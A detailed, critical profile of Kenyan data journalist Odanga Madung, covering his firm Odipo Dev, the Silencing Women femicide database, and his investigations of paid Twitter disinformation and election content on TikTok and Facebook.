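# Odanga Madung: his data journalism, platform investigations and views on AI in Africa

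## Career, and the data firm Odipo Dev

Odanga Madung is a Kenyan data journalist and researcher in Nairobi, where he co-founded the data firm Odipo Dev and serves as its managing director. He is known mainly for investigating disinformation on Twitter, TikTok and Facebook. *Mozilla Fellow Odanga Madung*, a profile by the Mozilla Foundation, which gave him his best-known fellowship, credits him with exposing a disinformation industry in Kenya and pushing the platforms to confront it. People who write about technology in Africa cite him because he gathers his evidence locally and companies overseas have had to respond to it.

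He has a bachelor's degree in actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and risk. He then moved into newsrooms through two early fellowships, which Mozilla Foundation does not date. Through Code for Africa, a network that supports data journalism on the continent, he helped Kenyan news organisations set up data and investigative desks. With DW Akademie, the training arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, he analysed and charted data on Kenya's air quality. By 2020 he was listed as a speaker at re:publica, a German conference on digital society, and re:publica's *Odanga Madung* describes his deepest interest as being "at the intersection between data and culture". Journalismfund's *Odanga Madung* describes him as a frequent contributor to the Kenyan newspaper Daily Nation, and he has since written columns on technology and politics for the Guardian, WIRED and CNN.

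### Odipo Dev

The biographies published by his fellowships call Madung a co-founder of the firm but don't name the other founders or give a founding year. The firm was operating by 2013. *Why you won’t be the same the next time you hear Uhuru*, a post on Odipo Dev's early blog, describes how its analysts followed that year's presidential election on Twitter. They wrote a script that searched for relevant hashtags every ten minutes for 30 days and collected more than 250,000 tweets. They sorted the tweets into one file per day and matched the words against a dictionary of emotions to estimate the public mood. They had the most trouble with Swahili, and had to assign most of the Swahili words to emotions themselves.

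For the post on Uhuru Kenyatta, who won that election, the firm downloaded 96 of his speeches and statements from the government's website and drew the words as a network. It sized each word by its betweenness, a measure of how often a word lies on the shortest path between other words. The analysts read Kenyatta's heavy use of "will" as a sign of confidence, and his near silence on the International Criminal Court, where he then faced charges, as a possible choice to play the matter down. Word counts can suggest such readings but can't confirm them, and the post ends by inviting readers to question the method.

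Odipo Dev's business focused on television at the time. In an Adweek interview, probably from 2014 because it mentions a recent World Cup, Madung presented Dive, a product that analysed the language of social media posts about Kenyan programmes. Stations, producers and advertisers could use it to learn what viewers were discussing without waiting for quarterly ratings reports. The firm was still looking for buyers for Dive, but it had already served companies in telecommunications, entertainment and market research.

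Odipo Dev's public work later turned towards politics and social questions. Its author page at the Kenyan analysis magazine The Elephant, *Odipo Dev*, lists pieces from 2018 onwards on corruption scandals, public tenders, media ownership, government debt and false claims about vaccines, and one from April 2026 on the political exploitation of young men. The firm's *Research Division* offers clients software-based and on-the-ground research, and its showcase projects include a study of how Kenyan news under-represents women. Descriptions of the firm have changed accordingly, from "data consultancy" in the Mozilla profile to "media and impact think tank" in Equimundo's *Odanga Madung*.

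### The Mozilla fellowship and later posts

Madung heard about Mozilla's fellowships from a friend, the former fellow Berhan Taye. Mozilla turned him down in 2019, but he applied again and joined the first cohort of the Tech and Society Fellowship, which Mozilla and the Ford Foundation formed in 2020 with special attention to the Global South. The 24-month programme placed ten fellows from five countries, each in a host organisation. Madung's host was the Poverty Eradication Network, a Nairobi civil society group concerned with local governance, public budgets and the freedom of civil society groups to operate. He thought they were matched because both cared about Kenya's civic health.

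During the fellowship he wrote reports on Twitter campaigns against Kenyan journalists, judges and activists, and on election falsehoods on TikTok. He told the Mozilla Foundation that the companies are responsible for such harm. He compared a platform to a coal plant that blows smoke into the neighbours' living room, and said nobody would tell the neighbours to keep their windows shut.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread on purpose, while misinformation is the broader term for false content, whatever the intent. A sock puppet account is one that somebody runs under a false identity to make a message look more widely supported than it is. A recommendation algorithm is the software a platform uses to choose what to show each user next, usually by predicting from past behaviour what that person will watch, click or share.

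Madung was also senior researcher for platform integrity at Mozilla, according to his fellow's profile at Harvard Kennedy School, *Odanga M*. He then received two fellowships at the school. The first, at the Carr-Ryan Center, a human rights centre, was for research on carbon offset schemes and the AI companies that back them. The second, at the Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, is for work on AI in African elections and government. The two Harvard profiles are undated, but Carnegie Council's *Odanga Madung*, which accompanies a podcast of 30 October 2025, lists him as a Harvard fellow. Shorenstein Center's *Odanga Madung* lists him as a board member of Amnesty International Kenya, and he also sits on the board of DW Akademie.

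### The Silencing Women database

Odipo Dev's most widely used project is Silencing Women, a public database of women killed in Kenya since 2016. The firm builds it with Africa Uncensored, an investigative news outlet, and Africa Data Hub, a data journalism collective. Work began in 2022, and the partners launched the database in January 2024.

Madung explained the origin of the femicide database to the journalist Soila Kenya (2025) in *How data journalists are uncovering scale, patterns of femicide in Kenya*. Odipo Dev had earlier helped build a database of police brutality as part of the Missing Voices consortium, and the team had seen activists use it. He hoped the new database would help Kenyan women "come together around a single-issue political cause". A team did the research. Africa Uncensored (2025) did not mention Madung in the press release for the second annual report. It named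 Patricia Andago as lead researcher and quoted her alongside Felix Kiprono, Odipo Dev's head of media, and Eric Mugendi, a senior editor at Africa Uncensored.

An entry usually starts with a news story. The team spent a year using Google's advanced search with words such as "woman", "girlfriend" and "murder", and read thousands of English-language results. They also searched Kenya Law, the national archive of court judgments, for the matching trials to learn how long each case took and how it ended. Odipo Dev's *Silencing Women* (2024) mentions help from local organisations and activists where records were sparse or inconsistent.

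The next step is to decide which killings are femicides, meaning killings in which the victim's gender played a part. Soila Kenya reports that the team used a list from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) and required a case to meet at least one of eight criteria:

- the killer had previously abused or harassed the victim
- she was a victim of illegal exploitation, such as trafficking or forced labour
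- somebody had abducted her or was holding her unlawfully
- she worked in the sex industry
- there was sexual violence before or after the killing
- the killer mutilated her body
- the killer disposed of her body in a public place
- the killing was a gender-based hate crime

A woman whose killer leaves her body in a sack by the road therefore counts as a victim of femicide even if nobody knows who he was. A woman shot by a stranger during a robbery would normally enter the database only as a murder. The list doesn't include the killer's relationship to the victim, so it is unclear how the team classifies a killing by a husband with no recorded history of violence. Africa Data Hub's *Femicide Cases in Kenya 2016-2024* describes the whole database as a record of women killed by partners or relatives, so the relationship probably counts too.

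By the end of 2024 the team had recorded more than 930 murders, 628 of which met the UNODC definition of femicide. There were 170 killings in 2024, double the annual average for 2016 to 2023, and 127 of them were femicides. A year later, Odipo Dev's *Counting the Cost* reported that 1,069 women had been killed from 2016 to 2025, 102 of them in 2025, and that 78 percent of the 1,069 killings were femicides.

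The rise in the femicide share can't be read as a trend. The share was about two-thirds in the earlier report and 78 percent a year later. Of 1,069 killings, 78 percent is roughly 834 femicides, some 200 more than the year before, but the database had grown by fewer than 140 killings. Even if every new entry was a femicide, the team must have reclassified at least sixty older killings as femicides.

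### What the counts can bear

Collins, Kimwaki and Njoki (2025) found at least 220 femicides in Kenya in 2025, more than double the figure of 102. They compiled their report, *She Did Not Die by Accident*, for the arts organisation Creatives Garage and Usikimye, a group that supports survivors of violence. Their criteria were looser than the UNODC list: the victim was a woman or girl, at least one credible source confirmed the killing, and there was evidence of a gender-related motive, a relevant relationship or "structural gender inequality".

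But most of the gap comes from the first three months. The 220 consist of 129 cases from January to March, when some official data was available, and 91 from April to December, after the government had stopped publishing. Nairobi Leo, a Kenyan news site, traces the 129 to figures from the police and the National Crime Research Centre for women murdered (43 in January, 42 in February and 44 in March). About half of those murders were linked to domestic matters. The total of 220 therefore combines a police count of murders with a count of femicides documented by civil society groups and the press, and some of the 129 might well fail the report's own test for femicide.

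| Year | Women killed, Silencing Women | Official figures | *She Did Not Die by Accident* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 95 | 534 femicides | |
| 2024 | 170 | 579 femicides | |
| 2025 | 102 | 129 women murdered, January to March only | 220 femicides |

After the police data ends, the two unofficial counts are similar. Collins and colleagues found about ten cases a month from April onwards, and Silencing Women averaged between eight and nine a month over the year. The police had been recording 43 a month. Counts that depend on news reports seem to include about a fifth of the women murdered in Kenya, and perhaps less in remote counties.

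This matters most for claims about change over time. The figure for 2023 comes from The Guardian Nigeria's *2024 ‘deadliest year on record’ for Kenyan women*, a news story on the second annual report. By that figure, killings in the database rose by 79 percent in 2024, while the official femicide count rose by 8 percent. In 2025 the database total fell by 40 percent, yet the police had counted more murdered women by the end of March than the database has for the entire year. Official records have limits too, since Kenyan law has no offence of femicide and it isn't clear what the police count as one. But the large swings in Silencing Women probably reflect how many killings the press covered and the team found more than how many took place. Protests against femicide had put the subject on front pages in early 2024 and again that December. Odipo Dev did not present the lower number for 2025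 as progress, and wrote that the data "shows continuity".

The team has acknowledged several gaps. The search covers only English-language news, so it probably misses killings reported only in Swahili or other local languages. When the researchers compared court judgments with press coverage for 2020 to 2024, they found more than 40 murder cases that had never been in the news, 12 of them in Bungoma county in the west. That comparison covers only cases that have reached a verdict, which takes four years on average. The 2024 count of 170 also excludes the women whose remains were found in a quarry at Kware, in Nairobi, that July. According to Africa Uncensored's *How 2024 Became the Deadliest Year for Women in Kenya* (2025), a local justice centre had confirmed 18 of those cases, and a suspect confessed to killing 42 women.

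The database is more reliable when describing the killings it contains. In the data to 2024, 72 percent of the murders took place at home, and husbands (40 percent) and boyfriends (23 percent) were the most common killers. Kiprono has said that the findings countered a common assumption that victims had put themselves in danger. In 2025, more than 70 percent of femicides with a known location still took place at home, and Collins and colleagues, using different sources, found that over two-thirds of cases occurred in private spaces. One team's search terms are unlikely to explain such a stable pattern, though both groups relied heavily on the press and would share any gaps in its coverage.

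The database's headline figures need care. Kiprono told the Global Investigative Journalism Network, for its article *How Data Journalism Is Changing the Face of Africa*, that husbands or boyfriends had killed 75 percent of the women. Africa Uncensored gives almost the same percentage for killings by anyone the woman knew, including friends and relatives. The sentencing data is harder to reconcile. In the report on 2024, the average prison term rose from 20 years to 23. A year later, Odipo Dev described a fall of roughly two years annually since 2022, to 16.5 years in 2025, which would put the 2024 average nearer 18 or 19. These accounts can't both be right, so anyone citing the database on sentencing would need to check the judgments.

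People use the data anyway, mostly because the government publishes nothing comparable. Citizen TV, the country's most-watched channel, and The Conversation have based coverage on it, and the band Sauti Sol drew on it for a song about femicide. The Guardian Nigeria reported "almost 200" women murdered in gender-based violence in 2024, but the database has 170 killings and 127 femicides. UN Women's *Femicide in Kenya* (2026), a technical brief on failures in the justice system, cites the dataset as showing that many victims had gone to the authorities several times and that police failed to record threats properly, but *Counting the Cost* has no figures on either point.

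Supporters of the database's makers most often mention its use in court. A judge referred to it when she sentenced Jowie Irungu to death for murdering the businesswoman Monica Kimani in her home in 2018. GIJN presents this as an almost immediate effect on the judicial system and says the data has informed prison sentences. Its account and Soila Kenya's show only that the judge cited the figures. Neither quotes her ruling or indicates that the sentence would have been different without the figures.

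## Investigations of paid disinformation on Twitter in Kenya

Between September 2021 and February 2022, during his Mozilla fellowship, Madung published three reports on disinformation-for-hire, the practice of paying people to post supplied messages to sway public opinion for a client. In Kenya, the people paid to do this tried to get hashtags onto the list of trending topics on Twitter, now called X. Twitter's trending algorithm picked the topics shown as most discussed in each country. The list was worth targeting because, as Madung wrote in WIRED's *In Kenya, Influencers Are Hired to Spread Disinformation*, Twitter strongly influences the Kenyan news cycle.

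### The Building Bridges campaigns

Madung wrote the first report, *Inside the Shadowy World of Disinformation for Hire in Kenya*, with Brian Obilo, a cybersecurity analyst who was also a Mozilla fellow. It covers the fight over the Building Bridges Initiative (BBI), a plan to amend Kenya's constitution. President Uhuru Kenyatta and his former rival Raila Odinga backed the plan, and Deputy President William Ruto opposed it. Activists in the Linda Katiba ("protect the constitution" in Swahili) movement went to court to stop it. The High Court ruled the plan unconstitutional in May 2021, and the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in August.

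Madung told VICE that the two researchers had noticed an odd pattern in which hashtags promoting the BBI or attacking its opponents shot up the trending list for one day and then vanished. To study these hashtags, they took data for 1 May to 30 June 2021 from Trendinalia, which records what has trended, and Sprinklr, which has access to Twitter's full archive. They also downloaded the text of 15,350 tweets with Twint, a package on GitHub. *How Twitter's Negligence is Harming Kenya's Democracy* (2022) reports 23,606 tweets and retweets from 3,742 accounts under 11 hashtags. The researchers counted each hashtag as a campaign, and eight of the 11 trended.

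A sudden burst of tweets is weak evidence on its own, since a court ruling or a football match can also cause one. The researchers also found synchronised posting times and groups of accounts that were created in the same period and used stock photographs as profile pictures. More than 15 accounts shared one picture. The researchers then interviewed influencers, who were paid to run such accounts, and some described their work.

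The hashtag #AnarchistJudges appeared on 18 May, days after the High Court's ruling. Anonymous accounts that looked automated posted it, and sock puppets retweeted it. Many of the tweets falsely claimed that the judges were involved in drug dealing, bribery and party politics. The hashtag became one of the country's top trending topics, so Kenyans who opened the list would have seen what looked like widespread anger at the court. According to the BBC's *Kenyan influencers paid to take 'guerrilla warfare' online*, the report compared the technique to "paying crowds to show up at political rallies".

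The figure of 3,742 accounts covers everyone who used the hashtags in the data, probably including people who joined in for free or wrote to object, so it shouldn't be read as the number of paid participants. The researchers counted at least 31 artificial political hashtags over the two months, about one every two days, but analysed only 11 closely.

Madung found little evidence that the campaigns changed anyone's opinion, but better evidence that they harmed their targets. Jerotich Seii, a member of Linda Katiba, said she had spent much of her time proving that she wasn't a front for somebody else. Another activist, Daisy Amdany, told the BBC that at least three people had taken a break because of the insults and misinformation. These accounts come from only a few activists, but they describe a direct effect. Obilo's statement that "millions of Kenyans are being manipulated on Twitter" goes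 further than the data, because a place on the trending list doesn't show how many people read the tweets or believed them.

### How the trade worked

Campaigns began in WhatsApp groups, where anonymous organisers sent participants a brief with the hashtag, the messages and images to post, and the people to attack. They also set a time for posting, because a hashtag was more likely to trend if the tweets came within a short period than if they were spread over a day. Participants posted from their own accounts and from sock puppets, and retweeted each other. The organisers judged the work mainly by whether the hashtag trended. One influencer said he wasn't sure what the job would look like without the goal of trending.

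The money came through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile-money service, sometimes before a campaign and sometimes after. Influencers reported earning $10 to $15 a day for taking part in three campaigns. More senior people supervised the hashtags for a monthly retainer, which the BBC puts at about $250 and Madung at up to $500.

Verified accounts were especially useful because a blue tick then meant that Twitter had confirmed the owner's identity, and influencers believed that tweets from such accounts helped a hashtag to trend. One influencer said that owners rented out their accounts for a cut of the proceeds, and the researchers saw screenshots in which another offered verified accounts for rent. But the Mozilla Foundation reported that when the researchers contacted the owners of the verified accounts in these campaigns, all of them denied renting out their accounts and said they had posted the hashtags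 on their own behalf. The screenshots are evidence that a rental market existed, but not that any of these owners had used it.

Nobody identified who paid for the BBI campaigns, and the influencers refused to name their clients. The messages favoured President Kenyatta's side, and one hashtag, #WakoraNetwork ("network of crooks"), reused a word he had applied to the judiciary in 2017 after judges annulled his election victory. Any of his supporters could have borrowed it. Twitter told the BBC that it could not independently confirm the payments but had found at least one network of coordinated accounts. The coordination is therefore well supported, but the evidence for the payments is anonymous testimony, and the link to any politician is a guess.

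### The Pandora Papers

The second report came out on 3 November 2021, a month after journalists published the Pandora Papers, a leak of documents about offshore wealth. Global Voices reported that the leak linked President Kenyatta and six relatives to 13 offshore investments. Many Kenyans on Twitter were outraged, and then large numbers of tweets defending him began to appear.

Madung and Obilo spent four weeks on this report, *How to Manipulate Twitter and Influence People*. They used Twitter's firehose, the complete stream of public tweets, and examined over 10,000 tweets and 2,000 accounts that had behaved inauthentically. Two hashtags supporting Kenyatta, #phonyleaks and #offshoreaccountfacts, trended. Several of the accounts had tweeted nothing but political hashtags for days, and many used the same images and phrases. Others imitated celebrities to attract readers.

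The clearest falsehood was an image of the economist Reginald Kadzutu with a quotation about the legality of offshore accounts, made to look as if it came from a BBC interview. Kadzutu and the BBC both confirmed that no such interview had taken place. But Madung said that some of the other tweets were "technically true". Those tweets were deceptive because they faked public support, a practice known as astroturfing. The 10,000 tweets were coordinated, but only some of them contained false claims.

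Influencers again described the trade, and some said they had worked in it for more than six years without getting caught. They did not name a client in this case either. When the Mozilla Foundation (2021) announced the report, it mentioned no account removals, and the fake BBC image was still on Twitter.

### CitizenGO and the reproductive health bills

Madung wrote the third report, *Exporting Disinformation* (February 2022), without Obilo. In it he named a possible client for the first time, CitizenGO, a Madrid-based conservative campaign group that opposes abortion and same-sex marriage. The report looks at Twitter campaigns around two Kenyan bills. The Reproductive Healthcare Bill would have banned forced sterilisation and provided free care before, during and after birth. The Assisted Reproductive Technology Bill, widely known as the surrogacy bill, would have regulated surrogacy and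 fertility treatment.

For *Exporting Disinformation*, Madung used the Twitter activity of CitizenGO and its staff between 2019 and 2021 to identify 11 campaigns with 20,811 tweets. Ten of the campaigns trended. Three influencers told him in interviews by phone and on WhatsApp that people acting for CitizenGO had paid them $10 to $15 per campaign. They said about 15 people took part, each with several sock puppet accounts.

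At those rates, 15 people would have cost $150 to $225 per campaign, before any organiser's share, and the ten campaigns that trended would have cost $1,500 to $2,250 together. These estimates assume that everyone worked on every campaign at the same rate. Ad Dynamo, an agency that sold Twitter advertising in Kenya, charged $3,500 for one day of a "promoted trend", an advertisement placed in the list of trending topics. Even if the true cost of a campaign was several times higher than estimated, a client could have bought a place on the list for much less than Twitter's own price. The pay was also attractive to the people doing the work. Shiundu and Jiménez (2022), in *New evidence of thriving ‘disinformation industry’ on Twitter is worrying*, point out that 74 percent of Kenyans in formal jobs earned less than about $15 a day.

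The evidence against CitizenGO is substantial but incomplete. The three influencers gave Madung screenshots of WhatsApp groups with the organisation's name and branding, where participants received instructions and reported on progress. CitizenGO's Africa account posted in seven of the 11 campaigns, and many of the images had its logo. But Madung could not confirm that anyone from CitizenGO was in the groups, and anyone could have copied the logo. He also found the campaigns by searching CitizenGO's accounts, which makes its presence under the hashtags weaker evidence. An advocacy group may openly promote a hashtag against a bill, but CitizenGO is accused of secretly paying other people to do so. The main evidence for that is the three influencers and their screenshots.

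Madung contacted CitizenGO several times before publication but received no answer. The group also did not respond to Quartz or to The Continent, whose article the Mail & Guardian published as *How a Spanish right-wing group incited a moral storm in Kenya* (2022). On its website, CitizenGO said only that it uses online petitions and "action alerts" to defend life, family and liberty.

Some of the 11 campaigns had little to do with the bills. #AnnKiokoAt33 and #CelebratingAnnKioko promoted CitizenGO's Africa director, and #IStandWithCitizenGO promoted the group. The Mozilla Foundation's *Exporting Disinformation* treats false claims unevenly. Its strongest example is the claim that children born through surrogacy are more likely to have behavioural and emotional problems, which a researcher at the African Population and Health Research Center said had no scientific backing. But its list of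 false claims includes the statement that surrogacy amounts to buying and selling children, which is a moral judgement. Madung also treats the label "abortion bill" as misleading, although the Mail & Guardian described the first bill as an attempt to expand access to safe medical abortion.

Parliament did not pass that bill, and its opponents celebrated with the hashtag #KihikaAbortionBillSuspended, which referred to Senator Susan Kihika. Madung wrote that the campaigns "may have influenced" lawmakers. Opponents had also delivered a petition to parliament, and many Kenyans hold conservative views on abortion, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the paid tweets.

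### Twitter's account removals

Twitter removed 100 accounts on 3 September 2021, less than 24 hours after the first report came out. These were about 3 percent of the accounts in the data, and the Mozilla Foundation later gave the number as over 100. In February 2022, Twitter permanently suspended more than 240 accounts in response to the third report, for breaking its rules on platform manipulation and spam. It said it had suspended more than 600,000 accounts worldwide for such behaviour since 2020. It did not answer Madung's questions about any partnerships with Kenyan civil society and health institutions.

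Madung welcomed the speed of the first removals. But he told Xavier Harding, in an interview for Mozilla's newsletter, that they had not fixed the problem, because the incentives remained and the trending algorithm kept resurfacing such campaigns. He and Obilo called Twitter's approach "whack-a-mole" in their report.

Later events support him. Twitter told VICE that the BBI network appeared to be connected to accounts it had already acted against in 2020. Mozilla Foundation (2022) said that many accounts in the CitizenGO campaigns had taken part in the earlier campaigns Madung had studied. A new hashtag opposing an East African bill on reproductive health, again with CitizenGO's branding, appeared after the suspensions and just before he published the third report.

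The researchers wanted changes to the trending list. Obilo proposed that Twitter pause it during elections and have human moderators check topics before they reached the top. Twitter had already switched the feature off temporarily in Ethiopia, so a pause was technically possible. Madung asked for regular public reports on enforcement and country-specific risk assessments. He accepted that false information would survive without the list, but thought it would be much harder to spread.

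He has been less consistent about whether Twitter had a reason to act. He told Harding that it did, because advertisers don't want to appear beside hate speech. But in his 2022 article he wrote that it arguably did not, because it sold advertising around the same trends.

### The trade after 2022

Other researchers have since found similar operations. Allen's *A question of influence?*, a study of the 2022 election for the Institute for Security Studies, describes a market for hashtags and tweets. Global Voices interviewed three influencers who had worked for Ruto's party in that election and earned about 1,000 Kenyan shillings ($7) per campaign. It also quoted the blogger Cyprian Nyakundi, who said that getting a hashtag to trend used to take about 20 accounts posting for two hours. It now took more than 30 accounts and over 1,600 posts from different locations, an increase apparently due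 to Twitter's defences.

DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) traced a network that promoted pro-government hashtags during the 2024 protests against a tax bill. The hashtags usually peaked on the first day and faded after the second, much like those in Madung's data. In one case, seven accounts posted an identical thread within three minutes. At least 29 accounts appeared to have links to Twiva, an influencer marketing firm that did not respond to questions. Anti-government hashtags still drew far more engagement, which suggests that paid campaigns struggle to draw attention away from a large popular movement.

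Amnesty International's *This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It* (2025) includes an interview with a man who ran paid campaigns for political and commercial clients, including government figures. He belonged to a WhatsApp network of around 20 people who aimed for the top five trends, at a total cost of 25,000 to 50,000 shillings ($190 to $390) a day. Madung sits on the board of Amnesty's Kenyan section, and the report cites his work, but the man's account is new evidence.

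| Source | Period | Reported pay per person |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Foundation | 2021 | $10–15 a day for three campaigns |
| Madung | 2020–2021 | $10–15 per campaign |
| Global Voices | 2022 election | about $7 per campaign |
| Amnesty International | 2024–2025 | about $10–20 a day, if the network split the money equally |

All of these figures come from people in the trade, most of them anonymous, and the units differ too much to show whether pay has risen. *Fake news-for-hire industry emerges as major threat to 2027 polls, study warns* (Kibii, 2026) reports on a study by the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, but the study took its figure of $10 to $15 per campaign from Mozilla, so it doesn't add to the evidence on price.

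Some of this work may no longer need a group. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) describes a threat report by the AI company Anthropic, which said a single operator had used its model Claude to mass-produce political posts ahead of Kenya's 2027 election. The posts attacked Kenyatta and former deputy president Rigathi Gachagua, and were written to look like grassroots opinion.

Outside researchers need access to X's data to check such campaigns. Madung's counts relied on Sprinklr and the firehose, and DFRLab used Meltwater Explore, a social media monitoring tool. Without similar access, either analysis would be hard to repeat, especially where X has since suspended the accounts.

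## Investigations of TikTok, Facebook and Twitter in elections

In June 2022 Madung turned from paid Twitter campaigns to how platforms handle elections, publishing three reports on the subject over the next two years. Elections are dangerous in Kenya. Violence after the disputed 2007 vote killed over 1,000 people and displaced almost 700,000, according to *Has Kenya democratized?* (Cheeseman, Kanyinga and colleagues, 2024). Disputes over the 2013 and 2017 results led to clashes between protesters and the security forces, and in 2017 the Supreme Court annulled Kenyatta's first victory that year. On 9 August 2022 Ruto narrowly beat Odinga. Odinga challenged the result, but the court upheld it and the country stayed largely calm.

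### TikTok before the vote

Madung's *From Dance App to Political Mercenary* (2022) came out two months before polling day. He used TikTok's search function with a list of candidates, parties, places, ethnic communities and other election terms, and collected 132 political videos from 33 accounts. The videos had more than 4 million views in total. He sorted them into incitement against communities and manipulated content.

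One of the incitement videos imitated a detergent advertisement. Over images of violence after earlier elections, its narrator said that UDA, Ruto's party, could remove "madoadoa" (Swahili for "stains") such as Kikuyus, Luhyas and Luos. The word was on a list of 23 hate speech terms that Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission had released that April, according to Mozilla Foundation's *As the electoral clock in Kenya “Tiks”* (2022). Many Kenyans would have recognised the video as a threat of ethnic violence, but a moderator who didn't know the word might have taken it for a joke about soap. Videos in this category had close to 1.2 million views.

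A typical piece of manipulated content was a fake Kenya Television Network bulletin with an invented opinion poll and dubbed narration. The bulletin, a fake Joe Biden tweet and several false newspaper covers together drew over 342,000 views. Madung also found a TikTok video that copied one of the most popular films from a 2017 campaign run by the Texas firm Harris Media, allegedly for Kenyatta's Jubilee party. That campaign had portrayed Odinga as a monster who would destroy the country, and the TikTok video put Ruto in his place.

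Two videos attacking Ruto account for nearly a quarter of all the views, so most of the others had much smaller audiences. One of the two showed him in a bloodstained shirt with a knife (505,000 views), and the other's caption claimed that he hated Kikuyus and wanted revenge (445,000). Because Madung searched for contentious terms, his sample doesn't measure how common such videos were among all those Kenyans watched on TikTok.

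The report's main weakness is that Madung had no data on what TikTok showed anyone in the For You feed, its main screen, where an algorithm selects videos for each user. He inferred that the feed had amplified the videos because many had far more views than their accounts had followers. The feed was probably the source of those extra views, but it routinely shows people videos from accounts they don't follow, so views well above the follower count are normal for any TikTok video that does well. To show that the algorithm favoured these videos, he would have needed to compare them with harmless political videos from similar accounts.

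In the report he wrote only that there "may have been some algorithmic amplification". He was less careful in *Online disinformation stokes tensions as Kenya elections near* (2022), a Thomson Reuters Foundation article in Context, where he said TikTok was "algorithmically amplifying" the content.

### Context bias and TikTok's response

Madung says the videos stayed online because of what he calls context bias, platforms' failure to understand the languages, politics and laws of countries far from their headquarters. His main source, former TikTok moderator Gadear Ayed, said she had reviewed 1,000 videos a day, which in an eight-hour shift leaves under 30 seconds for each. Moderators sometimes played videos at two or three times normal speed to meet their targets. TikTok also assigned them videos in languages they didn't know. Ayed once had to moderate videos in Hebrew and could judge only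 the pictures. She had no way to check whether a video was genuine, and a false one could stay up unless it broke some other rule.

Other former moderators confirmed the pressure to work fast. But Ayed was describing TikTok's moderation in general, and Madung could not find out how many moderators the company had assigned to Kenya. Context bias is a plausible explanation for these videos, but he did not have the internal records to prove it.

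TikTok reviewed the findings before publication and told Mozilla on 7 June that it had taken down several of the videos and accounts. Gizmodo's *Political Disinformation Is All Over Kenyan TikTok* noted that some of the videos were still up. By the time Context published its article later that month, TikTok had removed many of them or labelled them as sensitive. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company bans election misinformation and the promotion of violence, works with fact-checkers including the news agency AFP, and would add reliable election information to the app. TikTok's head of public policy in Africa told Context that a dedicated team was working on the Kenyan vote. Neither reply addressed the For You feed or moderators' workloads.

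The removals suggest that at least some of the videos broke TikTok's rules, but Madung did not claim that all of them did. He wrote that it was unclear whether some of the ethnic rhetoric met the company's definition of hateful ideology, and he saw this ambiguity as a fault in the rules.

### Promises and performance in August 2022

Before the election, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok announced fact-checking partnerships, digital literacy programmes, meetings with local groups, and plans to promote reliable information and to label or remove harmful posts. None of them said how much they were spending. Techweez (2022), a Kenyan technology site, reported that Meta, which owns Facebook, had formed an election team that included Kenyans and had permanent staff in the country working on policy, communications and products.

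In *Opaque and Overstretched, Part II*, published that November, Madung compared these promises with what happened. After the polls closed, the electoral commission released over 46,000 result documents so that anyone could add up the votes. Parties, newsrooms and NGOs kept their own tallies, which showed different candidates ahead. The commission did not declare Ruto the winner until 15 August, and in the meantime false and premature claims spread on all three platforms.

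| Platform | Political advertising | Measures for the Supreme Court case | Labels on premature victory claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Allowed, with verified advertisers and a public archive | None | Barely any visible |
| Twitter | Banned | Election centre | On some posts |
| TikTok | Banned | None | On some posts |

Twitter and TikTok put warnings on some posts that called the result early but left others with the same claim unmarked, sometimes when they came from the same account. Madung argued that patchy labels can do harm because readers may take an unlabelled post as accurate. On Facebook, Dennis Itumbi, a digital strategist in Ruto's coalition, declared Ruto the winner in a live broadcast that drew more than 370,000 views and carried no warning. The claim turned out to be correct, but it was premature, and the other two platforms had undertaken to label posts of that kind.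 Madung gives examples of inconsistent labelling but no figure for the share of such posts that went unlabelled.

Madung's evidence on advertising is firmer because it comes from Facebook's own archive. Kenyan law bans campaigning on election day and the two days before, but he found ads from both main coalitions in that period. In Mombasa, where the commission had postponed the vote for governor, one candidate ran 17 ads after campaigning was supposed to stop. Madung also found seven ads with premature tallies or announcements of results, none of which had a warning.

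The seven ads are better evidence than the Mombasa ads that Meta failed to enforce its policies, because they broke its own ban on premature claims of victory. The Mombasa ads broke Kenya's election rules, and Meta's advertising standards leave it to advertisers to obey local law. Madung acknowledged that seven ads might not seem dangerous, but he argued that Meta should control advertising more tightly than any other part of the platform because it takes money for every ad. If it missed violations there, he said, it was unlikely to be catching them elsewhere. He also noted that Meta had announced restrictions on political ads in the week before the US midterm elections that November.

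Meta replied that it had prepared for a year and had acted against specific threats in Kenya. It said it had three fact-checking partners there (AFP, PesaCheck and Africa Check), and that its labels, verification and public ad library had no equivalent for political ads on television or radio. Madung found the reply insufficient because Meta did not explain why it had sold ads during the silence period or accepted money for election misinformation. But Meta had a point about the library, since Madung could not have counted the ads without it.

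Madung also wrote that platforms were "largely to blame" for the confusion after the vote. This claim goes beyond his evidence, because conflicting tallies of genuine documents would have made people anxious on any medium, and he had no way to separate that effect from the platforms' own. Other researchers disagree about how much social media mattered in 2022. ISS Today's *Just who is stirring up disinformation in Africa?* (2022) reported early signs that it had shaped the race. Cheeseman and colleagues concluded that it had become more central to campaigns without transforming them.

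### The database of platform pledges

Madung looked beyond Kenya in his third report, *Platforms, Promises and Politics* (2024), which he wrote with Mozilla's open-source research team. It is based on a database of more than 200 election announcements that technology companies made from 2016 to 2023, covering 27 countries. Meta made 96 of the announcements and TikTok made 21.

The report's best-known figure, given in a Mozilla Foundation press release (2024), is that at least 62 percent of the 197 measures aimed at a particular place were for the United States or Europe. That left about 75 for what Mozilla calls the Global Majority, meaning countries outside North America and Europe. African countries had the fewest. In North America and Europe the companies did more to oversee political advertising, while in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines they concentrated on fact-checking,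 moderation policies and meetings with local groups.

Counting announcements measures how much public attention a company gives a country, not what it spends there or what its measures achieve. A blog post about a voting reminder counts as much as a programme that employs hundreds of moderators. The companies often bundled several African countries into one announcement, which could lower Africa's count even if the work were the same. The United States also holds national elections every two years, so a fair comparison would need to allow for the number of elections and users in each region. In the press release Madung called the pattern a "skewed allocation of resources", but his report shows that the companies rarely disclosed their resources and gave specific figures only for Nigeria and Germany.

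Madung also found that 2023 was on course for the fewest announcements since 2017, despite more than 30 general elections. He linked the fall to staff cuts, including Elon Musk's dismissal of X's election integrity team. That may well be right, but companies could also have made fewer announcements because they already had standing policies.

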